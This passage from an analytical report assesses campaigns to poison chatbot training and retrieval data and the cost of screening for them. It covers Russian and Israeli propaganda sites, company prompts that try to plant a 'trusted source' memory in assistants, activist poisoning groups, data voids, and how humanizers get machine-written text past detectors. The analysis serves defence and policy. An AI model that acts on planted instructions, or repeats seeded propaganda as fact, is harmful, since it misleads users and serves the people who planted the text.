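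### States that already publish propaganda

A state that already publishes propaganda can attack even if q is tiny, because reaching models costs it almost nothing extra. The scripted newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues traced into training data had already served their purpose with Chinese readers.

The Pravda network is also cheap to run. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts 150 sites in the network. At $10 each, their domain names would cost $1,500 a year. The real figure is probably lower, since several, such as NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com, share one domain. Servers and software cost more, but the network mostly republishes existing material, so its operators don't have to pay for original reporting.

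Hardly anyone reads these sites. Pravda-en.com averages 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT, and the network's Telegram channels average 43 followers. NewsGuard infers that the operators publish for search engines and crawlers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, described such a strategy to Russian officials in January 2025. He complained that existing models had learned from Western media and said that by spreading Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

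Dougan had reason to talk up his methods to that audience. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid by volume would also produce millions of unread pages whether or not a model learned from them.

### Israel's contracts for chatbot answers

Israel has paid American firms to influence chatbots. In August 2025 it signed a $6 million contract with Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. American law requires firms that do political work for foreign governments to publish their contracts. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft found that the Clock Tower X contract included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract also covered social media, with a target of 50 million impressions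 a month.

It is unclear how much of the money was for chatbots. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and describes the websites as part of it. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, all for "Digital Advertising". The Intercept (2026) reported that millions went to subcontractors such as SparkFire, an AI company running a mass texting campaign. The $46.5 million is therefore an upper limit on the cost of the chatbot work, which was probably far lower.

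The firm set up at least 11 websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. They look like the sites of independent organisations, but each carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of Israel. Parscale told the newspaper that the sites correct false claims by Iran, but the campaign is propaganda even if every article is accurate.

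The sites were built for retrieval. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the contractors describe building a simulated AI platform to test which pages it would pick up. It favoured well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew did this work, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, and that the aim is to make a client's information more likely to turn up when someone asks a question. The timing also suggests that the sites were meant for retrieval, because they published hundreds of pages in the weeks after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, when a model trained on those pages would have been many months away.

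A second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, presents itself as a think tank. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm, Piro, runs it and that every article's headline is a question. The site includes a file meant to help language models read it. A detection tool classified all three articles that 404 Media tested as entirely AI-written.

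Gizmodo cites a Guardian count of 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, in nine days. That is about 750,000 tokens, which Claude Fable 5.2 could generate for about $30 at its list price, excluding prompts and reasoning. The invoices to Israel's media agency for the project total $1 million. They also cover audience research, scripts, distribution and evaluation, but the comparison suggests that the price of text matters little to such a client.

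Contractors earn their fees whether or not a chatbot changes its answers. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but declined to provide data. A client can check whether a chatbot cites a page, but would find it much harder to tell whether the citation changed anyone's mind. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year, according to a Pew survey that Axios cites. The war could easily have outweighed any effect the campaign had, so the rise doesn't show that the campaign failed.

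Israel also pays for other kinds of publicity. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* describes a separate contract worth up to $900,000 for social media influencers. A few websites add little to such spending. Unless the sites block crawlers, pages written for retrieval can also end up in a training corpus, which gives the client a second chance at no extra cost.

### Companies that want recommendations

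Piro sells the same service to companies under the name AI Story Optimization. It identifies the forum threads, reviews and video transcripts that chatbots draw on most, then tries to improve what those sources contain about a brand.

Some companies have used a cheaper method that relies on neither training nor retrieval. In February 2026 Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button* described web pages with a button that opens the reader's AI assistant and enters a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that second instruction in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including health and finance sites and a security vendor.

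Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Free tools generate the links, so the method costs almost nothing, and a company can test it on its own assistant the same day. But each click affects only one user, who can delete the stored memory. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its Copilot assistant.

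For a company selling a product, the button is better than planted training data on almost every term of the formula. It works at once, and the company can see whether it worked. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for Citroën over Renault in small models. That preference would be worth a great deal in a commercial chatbot, but a carmaker would have to pay for the planting long before finding out whether it had worked.

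### Activists and pranksters

Poison Fountain targets training data by giving website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to faulty text. Futurism reports that the text includes computer code with logic errors. The organisers say "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to the human species. An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that people at major American AI companies are among those behind the project.

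Activists like these need much less precision than a propagandist. They don't care which answers get worse or which developer's model is affected, so they have many more ways to succeed. However, their errors may do less damage per document. Krestnikov's small models learned consistent mistakes more readily than random ones, and miscellaneous bugs are closer to random.

An activist can also gain without changing any model. If developers avoid certain sites for fear of poisoned pages, a writer who objects to scraping has succeeded. An activist who wants AI to cost more succeeds if developers spend extra money on screening. Every other attacker would prefer that developers not notice the poisoning.

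Commercial chatbots are hard to damage with this kind of campaign because their developers filter and review the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised models for hospitals and banks may be easier to damage, since they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. But few activists would see damage to a medical assistant as progress towards their goals.

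Other people plant false text for fun. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai write that Vice President JD Vance has died of rabies. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search summary reported that President Trump had also died, after catching rabies from Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the group and partly to software that combined several sources badly. The group wants to corrupt models, but in this case the false text reached the summary through retrieval rather than training. The error also gave members a screenshot to share, which is much of their reward.

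A Reddit group whose volunteers try to plant false text in AI training data had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Unpaid volunteers lower the cost of an attack. Shifting a small model's preference between two companies might take roughly 130,000 comments, or about three per follower. But most followers of any Reddit group only read it, and a group that can't agree on which falsehood to plant will spread its effort over hundreds.

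### Data voids

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says he also got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to spread the story.

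The chatbots had found the article by searching, not through training, since no developer trains and releases a model on a page within a day. If Germain had deleted the article, they would probably have stopped repeating it soon afterwards. Bruce Schneier nevertheless posted an extract from Germain's account under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* and wrote that all it takes is to create a website.

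The hoax worked so well because nobody else had written about the subject. A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that answers rely on unreliable ones. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and it also affects chatbots that search the web. Planted text seems to have more effect in training, too, when little other text answers the same question.

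Data voids make q large, but B is usually small because subjects with few reliable pages are mostly ones that few people ask about. Presumably almost nobody wanted to know about hot-dog-eating journalists before February 2026, for example. An attacker profits most when many people ask about a subject before any reliable source has covered it, as with breaking news or a newly launched product.

Those exceptions help an attacker much less in training. Reporters fill the gap within a few days of a major event, and by the time a developer assembles a corpus, the early falsehoods compete with months of better coverage. The voids that stay open long enough to matter for training are on subjects that no journalist covers, such as the record of a minor official or a small company. Languages with little text online have more of these voids. A local rival or a neighbouring government might care a great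 deal about such a subject, but it won't be worth $46.5 million to anyone.

### Two audits of Pravda's influence

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that a third of the answers it got from ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test the following month and found a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
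| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, each asked three ways) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to Pravda but different rates of false answers. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain much of that gap.

NewsGuard asked about each claim once neutrally, once as though it were true, and once in an attempt to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. The overall figure combines all three, so it is a poor measure of what happens when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

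Five of the 13 prompts in the second audit came from NewsGuard's report, and they produced 160 answers. The whole audit found only 21 false answers, so at most 13% of those 160 were false. The choice of claims therefore can't explain the whole difference. The chatbots tested and the phrasing of each claim also differed.

Both samples are smaller than they look. Alyukov and colleagues gave each chatbot each prompt eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time, so the 416 answers amount to little more than 52 separate observations. Gemini's answers varied more and were the most often wrong, at 13.5%. NewsGuard covered more chatbots but used only 15 claims, which it chose itself, and Alyukov and colleagues criticise it for not publishing the full set of prompts. Four days after the audit came out, NewsGuard (2025) announced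 a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations. It therefore has a commercial interest in an alarming result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, not to LLM grooming. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda in answers to many kinds of questions. Instead, of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, 20 from prompts about obscure claims that only Pravda had covered, and none from prompts about the three widely debunked claims.

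This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely meet Pravda's stories, but it doesn't rule out grooming. An operator who wants chatbots to cite a site would benefit from publishing on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately. Lawfare more usefully distinguishes false stories that end up in search results after many sites repeat them from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. The pages a chatbot cites can look the same in both cases.

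Only four of the 34 answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more credibility than it deserves even when the chatbot doesn't endorse Pravda's story.

### Newer tests on the Clock Tower X sites

In 2026, journalists who tested whether chatbots would cite Parscale's websites also got conflicting results. Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The answer was "Yes", and the top source was one of the sites. Microsoft's Copilot cited the sites too. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them, and Axios found none in a ChatGPT search.

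These results are compatible because the journalists who found citations used different chatbots from those who found none. Copilot had also produced almost all the Pravda links in the 2025 audit by Alyukov and colleagues. When Drop Site asked about the latest news from one of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out that Israel had paid for it, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The search system behind a chatbot, and how the chatbot uses the results, may matter more than how many pages an attacker publishes.

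None of these tests is large enough to give a rate. They also lack a comparison, so they can't rule out that Perplexity would have answered "Yes" even if the site had never existed.

### Training or retrieval

NewsGuard wrote mainly of "retrieved data", and one chatbot in its audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit came out and far too recent for training. Readers have nonetheless taken NewsGuard's result as evidence about training. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises it that way, and Drop Site supports its own story with the finding that 250 documents can give a model a backdoor.

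The false answers without a Pravda link are harder to interpret. NewsGuard's percentages imply 151 false answers, and only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. The chatbot may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, or repeated it from a prompt that assumed it was true. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so their answers would have no link wherever the claim came from.

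To find out what a model learned in training, a tester would have to turn off web search and ask neutral questions about claims that circulated before the model's training cutoff. Asking an older model the same questions would help, because a claim that both models repeat may have come from somewhere other than the new pages. DFRLab's tests of Llama, run without search results, came closer to this than either audit, but they could not cover Pravda.

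## Screening a whole corpus automatically

Screening text with software costs far less than writing it, contrary to the argument's fifth premise. But software cheap enough to run on every page mostly detects a page's subject, its style or whether a model wrote it, and these are weak clues to whether the page is true.

### The price of labelling every page

Essential AI built *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in which every document has labels for subject, page type, difficulty and quality. A small model labelled all 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 hours on GPUs, the processors that run language models. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the labelling would cost about $180,000, or about $7.60 per million documents.

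A larger model would have cost far more. Essential AI used Qwen2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to label about 105 million documents, then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to copy those labels. The small model needed no instructions in its prompt and wrote its labels in 51 tokens instead of 791, so it worked 50 times as fast. Its labels agreed with those of two stronger models almost as often as the large model's did. The costs below are based on Essential AI's measured speeds and the same $2 an hour.

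| Labelling model | GPU-hours per million documents | Cost per million documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, scores without written output | 1.5 | $3 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, short written labels | 4 | $8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, full instructions | 198 | $397 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 514 | $1,029 |

An attacker pays about 0.07 cents to generate a 1,000-token article with the cheapest model in the earlier price comparison. That is about 90 times the cost of labeling a document with Essential AI's small model, and even Qwen2.5 32B can label one for 0.04 cents. But the developer has to label every page, so screening a crawl of 2 billion pages with the small model would cost about $15,000.

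Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the model the developer is training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They estimate that filtering took 0.83% of the arithmetic operations used in training. But it occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours that training took. The count of operations leaves out work on ordinary processors, and the GPUs may have stood idle during some of that work. Anyone renting the machines pays for the time, so the 18% figure is a better measure of what filtering costs.

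Labelling takes far less time relative to training for larger models, because training time grows with the number of parameters and tokens, while labelling time depends only on the text and the labelling model. Scaled up from O'Brien and colleagues' figure, training a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 21 million GPU-hours, and labelling all of Essential-Web would add 0.4% to that. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, the same labelling would add roughly 50%. A small developer can avoid this work by downloading the labels that Essential AI has published.

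### A cheap filter before a costly one

A developer can run an expensive model on only the documents that a simpler check flags. O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. In the two-stage version of the filter, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples then determined which of the other 8.42% to remove.

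If the first filter costs c₁ per document, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a share e of the documents, then:

**cost per document = c₁ + e × c₂**

Suppose the 0.5-billion-parameter model screens every document for $8 per million and sends 8.42% of them on to Qwen2.5 32B, which adds $33. The total is $41 per million documents, compared with $397 for running Qwen2.5 32B on all of them. If the smaller model sent on only 1%, the total would be $12.

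The second filter checks only the documents that the first one flags, so the first should flag too many rather than too few. In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' first filter, a word list, caught 98% of the dangerous ones, and more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

A word list can find pages about virology because nobody can write about virology without its vocabulary. It can't find false claims, because a page that gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening uses the same words as a page that gives the right one. At best, a first filter that uses little compute can pick out pages on subjects that attackers care about and leave the rest unchecked.

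Politics is an obvious choice of topic to check. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two models of about 30 billion parameters to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They took samples because they could not afford to run the models on whole corpora. Of about 474,000 documents sampled from Dolma 3, 6% leaned left or right. Checking all 3.15 billion of Dolma 3's web documents with a model like Qwen2.5 32B would cost a developer about $1.25 million. Checking only that 6% would cost about $75,000, plus about $25,000 to find them with a small model.

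However, the small model would miss some. In a test on American news, even the two larger models found only about two thirds of the slanted articles. The third they missed would never reach the second filter. Finding a slanted article also doesn't show whether it is false.

### What quality filters reward

FineWeb-Edu is a widely used subset of FineWeb, selected with a typical quality filter. A large Llama model scored 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to predict the scores. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed about 92% of FineWeb, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on the remaining pages.

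Chatbots write like textbooks by default, so a planted document written by one can easily score well. Penedo and colleagues found that the filter also raised the share of pages on education, history, culture and politics and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel. Well-organised propaganda about history or politics may therefore be more likely to pass than an honest travel review.

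One of Essential-Web's labels is "technical correctness", which the labelling model judges from the page alone. The label may catch a botched proof, because the mistake is on the page, but it can't catch a wrong date in a well-written local history. The researchers checked the model's labels against those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not against the facts. Agreement between strong models was also unusually low for correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.60 for correctness on randomly chosen pages, its lowest result, and 0.80 on average across all labels.

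### Detectors of machine-written text

A developer could instead try to reject everything a language model wrote. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose likely words. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Neither kind tests whether a text is true, and both help against planted documents only when attackers use models and leave the output unedited.

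The best commercial detectors rarely make mistakes on unaltered text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them as available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. The detectors missed 1% or less of the text that three leading models wrote from a short prompt. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and a set of texts from recent models. In an earlier comparison, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source detectors did much worse, wrongly flagging up to 78% of human text.

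Detection results are less consistent outside benchmarks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, and the two detectors disagreed on 118. In nearly all of these cases, Pangram classified the article as machine-written and GPTZero classified it as human. Many detectors also have a "mixed" category for partly machine-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" as machine-written and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold. Commercial detectors also lose accuracy on texts under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, and the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged 37.5 words.

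Attackers can also disguise the text. In Epoch AI's test, models that imitated an author's style after reading five passages got past the detectors 10% to 18% of the time, and 24% to 29% of the time in scientific writing. Text can get past detectors more often if it is run through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites machine text so that detectors classify it as human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of machine-written abstracts after the commercial humanizer Undetectable AI rewrote them.

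Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested a humanizer that anyone can download. With each detector set to flag 5% of human texts, four detectors missed most of the texts the humanizer had rewritten. Jev, a general-purpose decision model, did much better when simply asked who had produced the text.

| How the text was made | Detectors | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Written from a short prompt | Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai | 0–1% |
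| Written in imitation of an author | Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai | 10–18% |
| Rewritten by an open humanizer | Jev | 43% |
| Rewritten by an open humanizer | Four others, three of them open classics | 80–95% |
| Rewritten by Undetectable AI | Pangram, GPTZero | over 96% |

The rows come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable. Results depend heavily on which detector is matched with which humanizer. In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram held up fairly well against another humanizer, StealthGPT. Detector companies can also retrain their detectors on a humanizer's output once they have samples of it.

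Humanizers sometimes damage the facts in a text. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial humanizers and found that each changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained any. An attacker trying to plant a particular year would lose some documents this way. But the open humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in government texts, so the attacker could avoid losing many.

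Some attackers avoid detection unintentionally. DC Weekly's operators had a model rewrite existing articles, and rewritten human text is harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which two open detectors, set to a 1% false positive rate, caught 91% to 94% of text written from scratch by a model but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

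The accurate detectors are also expensive at this scale. In the Jabarian and Imas study, Pangram cost 2.28 cents per machine-written text correctly identified, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests study reveals*. The price per text scanned can't be higher than that, so scanning 2 billion pages would cost at most $46 million. An open version of Pangram processes about 30 texts a second, according to Visokay and colleagues. If that speed is for one GPU, scanning the same pages would cost about $37,000.

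The open version wrongly flags far more pages. Visokay and colleagues ran both versions on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. The commercial version flagged 2 pages and the open one flagged 1,593, although the researchers had set the open one to a false-positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts. Because of the commercial version's cost, they used it only for checks like this one.

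### A limit in theory

Language models learn to imitate human text, so detection may get harder as they improve. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), proved a limit that no detector can beat. It depends on the total variation distance between machine text and human text, written δ. Any detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. The largest difference that any such division can produce between the share of machine text flagged and the share of human text flagged is δ. It is 1 if the two kinds of text never overlap and 0 if they are statistically identical. It follows that:

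**detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + δ**

If δ is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human text can catch at most 11% of machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues state the limit in terms of AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. AUROC can't exceed ½ + δ − δ²/2. When δ is 0.1, that limit is 0.595, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this limit is much less restrictive for a detector that sees more than one sample. Small differences add up over n independent samples from the same source, so the distance between the human and AI collections approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. A standard inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2), where δ is the distance for a single sample. With δ at 0.1 and 1,000 samples, the bound is 0.987, enough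 for nearly perfect detection.

The two results are compatible, and together they imply that a website is easier to detect than a comment. A propaganda site with thousands of machine-written pages gives the detector thousands of samples, although pages generated from the same prompt are not fully independent. An attacker who leaves one short comment on each of 6,300 blogs gives it only a short sample on each page, and nothing obvious connects the comments. Neither proof gives a value for δ. The detectors' success on unaltered text suggests that δ is still large for ordinary passage-length model output, and a humanizer in effect reduces it.

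### Rejecting every machine-written page

About 24% of crawlable pages contain machine-written or machine-edited text, and Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages. The share is higher among new pages. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of the Internet Archive that put it at about 35% of new English-language pages by mid-2025, and one by the firm Graphite that found nearly half of new English-language articles to be mainly machine-written. The share Graphite measured had been roughly stable since early 2025.

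A developer with Dolma 3's surplus of cleaned pages could lose that much text and still have enough to train on. But the loss is growing, because the machine-written share of all pages has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. The loss would also be uneven, since machine-written text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but 5.8% of .gov pages, and is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones.

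In return, the developer would get little protection from a careful attacker. If a humanizer gets 96% of documents past the detector, the attacker needs to place only about 4% more. Rewriting a document with a cheap model costs about as much as writing it, well under a cent. If the attacker instead imitates an author and the detector misses only 10% of the documents, the attacker needs ten times as many, and placing them may become expensive.

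A detector may still be worth running to catch careless attackers. DC Weekly's operators, for example, left a model's notes in their published articles, so they probably wouldn't have bothered with a humanizer. A developer could use the detector's score as one signal among several instead of rejecting a quarter of the web on that score alone.

### Removing whole subjects

*TildeOpen LLM* describes screening real propaganda out of the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. After blocking known propaganda sites, the developers still found anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents.

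This kind of filter is cheap and doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. It also catches propaganda copied to other sites, which a blocklist misses. An attacker can't get past it by improving the prose, because a story about the war in Ukraine still has to mention the war.

The filter removes good text as readily as propaganda. It presumably removed independent Russian reporting on the war, histories of the Soviet Union and advice for gay teenagers. The team could accept the loss because it had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian left, and the model could still learn about these subjects from other languages. If the removed documents were of average length, the 5% removed would be about 4 billion tokens, more than the 3.6 billion the team had for all of Macedonian.

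The model's benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so they don't show whether the filter made its answers about Russia more accurate. The filter could make some answers less accurate, because it also removes true text that contradicts planted claims. A false claim about the war that ended up in a cluster about travel or cooking would stay in the corpus, with less Russian text to contradict it than before.

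### Twenty million wrong rejections

Planted pages are so rare that even an accurate detector would reject far more good pages than planted ones. Suppose a crawl contains 2 billion pages, of which 20,000 are planted, and a detector catches 90% of the planted pages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch 18,000 planted pages and wrongly flag about 20 million good ones.

| | Planted pages | Other pages |
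|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18,000 | 19,999,800 |
| Kept | 2,000 | 1,979,980,200 |

About one in 1,100 rejected pages was planted. If a platform screened its users this way and each page were someone's account, it would suspend 20 million innocent people to stop 18,000 offenders. If a tenth of those innocent people appealed and each appeal took five minutes to review, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Even one doubtful verdict can hurt someone. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

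A corpus builder can discard a page without accusing anyone or hearing an appeal. The builder loses 1% of its pages, but most of those would never have reached a model. At Dolma 3's overall survival rate of 1.2%, about 240,000 of the 20 million rejected pages would have made the final mix, and billions of unused pages could replace them. The builder also doesn't need to find out which rejected pages were really planted, which would be by far the most expensive part of screening.

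Training experiments suggest that discarding text does little harm to a model's general performance. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a later stage, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. Models trained with their other filters scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. Penedo and colleagues trained a model on FineWeb-Edu, which leaves out 92% of FineWeb, and it scored 33.6% on a broad test of knowledge after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next best dataset took 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

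In exchange, the detector forces an attacker to plant ten times as many documents to get the same number through. The ordinary filters then let through roughly 5% of text without copies, so of the 2,000 planted pages the detector misses, about 100 would reach the final mix, instead of 1,000 without the detector. That is fewer than the 250 used in the backdoor experiments, though an attacker with enough money could plant 200,000 pages to get 1,000 through again.

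The detector is the invented part of this example. No one has shown that a program can detect 90% of planted falsehoods with a false-positive rate of 1%. If attackers learned to evade the detector and its detection rate fell to 4%, it would catch 800 planted pages and still reject 20 million other pages.

### Whose pages are lost

Detectors' mistakes are not random, so they could do more harm than losing a random 1% of the web, which would do little. On pages from before 2022, the open version of Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones (English and another language). At those rates, in a crawl of 2 billion pages with the language mix of August 2026, it would wrongly reject about 22 million human-written English-only pages and 114 million human-written bilingual ones, even though there are fewer bilingual pages. At the commercial version's error rate,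 there would be about 150,000 wrong rejections across all languages.

The open version's mistakes also cluster by site, which Visokay and colleagues take as a sign that it responds to page templates rather than the writing. A bilingual town council could lose its whole website from the corpus because of its template. Unusual prose is also at risk. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction passages in Epoch AI's test, compared with 1% of the blog posts and scientific texts.

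A developer barely notices such losses in English, where similar pages are plentiful. The TildeOpen team had 397 billion tokens of English but only about 10 million of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, and used its Latgalian text more than twice to compensate. A wrongly rejected Latgalian page has no replacement, and its author will probably never learn of the rejection. The mistake costs the developer almost no money, but it leaves Latgalian speakers with a chatbot that has less information about them.

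Detectors also protect these speakers less, because they work least well in the languages where false text is easiest to plant. The open version of Pangram caught 72% of fully machine-written English text on one benchmark but 36% of machine text in a set of other languages. The commercial version caught 71% in those other languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, but that takes labelled examples. Visokay and colleagues had none for the languages of more than half the non-English pages they sampled.

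## Checking claims one by one, by machine and by hand

Checking a claim, such as the year a bridge opened, requires a source other than the page that makes it. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a screen that looks only for suspicious wording and contradictions in text a chatbot has retrieved. It caught every document to which they had added a crude instruction, but only 20% of those they had subtly reworded and none in which they had swapped a name or number. They tested only about 15 altered documents of each kind. Catching a swapped number requires looking it up elsewhere, which can cost far more than writing the false text.

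### The steps of a fact-check

A fact-checker splits a text into claims, then searches for evidence on each one, compares the sources and gives a verdict. VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of machine-written misinformation, includes a false news report on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision of March 2024. The report gave annual inflation as 3.8%. An automated checker searched for the figure and opened the official statistics, which put inflation at 3.2%. Prices had risen 3.8% only if food and energy were left out, so the checker labelled the claim "conflicting". It found one of the report's five claims supported, two conflicting and two refuted.

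All nine people, institutions and contact details in the report were real, so checking the names would not have exposed it. But the report first described the vote as unanimous and later as 9–1, a contradiction that a careful reader could catch without looking anything up.

Each claim has to make sense on its own before anyone can look it up. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a model split chatbot answers into single statements, replace pronouns with names and restore missing dates. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average. The researchers also set a date at which each claim had to be true, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

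The last step depends on how strict the checker is. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes two automated checkers that examined the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. Both found an estimate of 53.5% for 2022. One accepted this as close enough. The other, which followed the guidelines of the news agency AFP, required a figure for 2020 and ruled the evidence insufficient. Professional fact-checkers had rated the claim as supported.

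### What VEX-Bench measured

Huang and colleagues had seven models write 5,880 articles on 60 topics in six fields, including health, politics and finance. Some articles were invented and others were misleading rewrites of real news. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked them, with instructions to extract 10 to 20 claims from each article, search the web, open the pages it found and copy out the passages that supported each verdict. The costs below are averages in US cents per article and exclude failed or refused attempts at writing.

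| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking: model | Checking: search | Checking: total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 6.03 | 9.44 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 6.39 | 11.50 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 7.24 | 14.36 | 21.60 | 169 |
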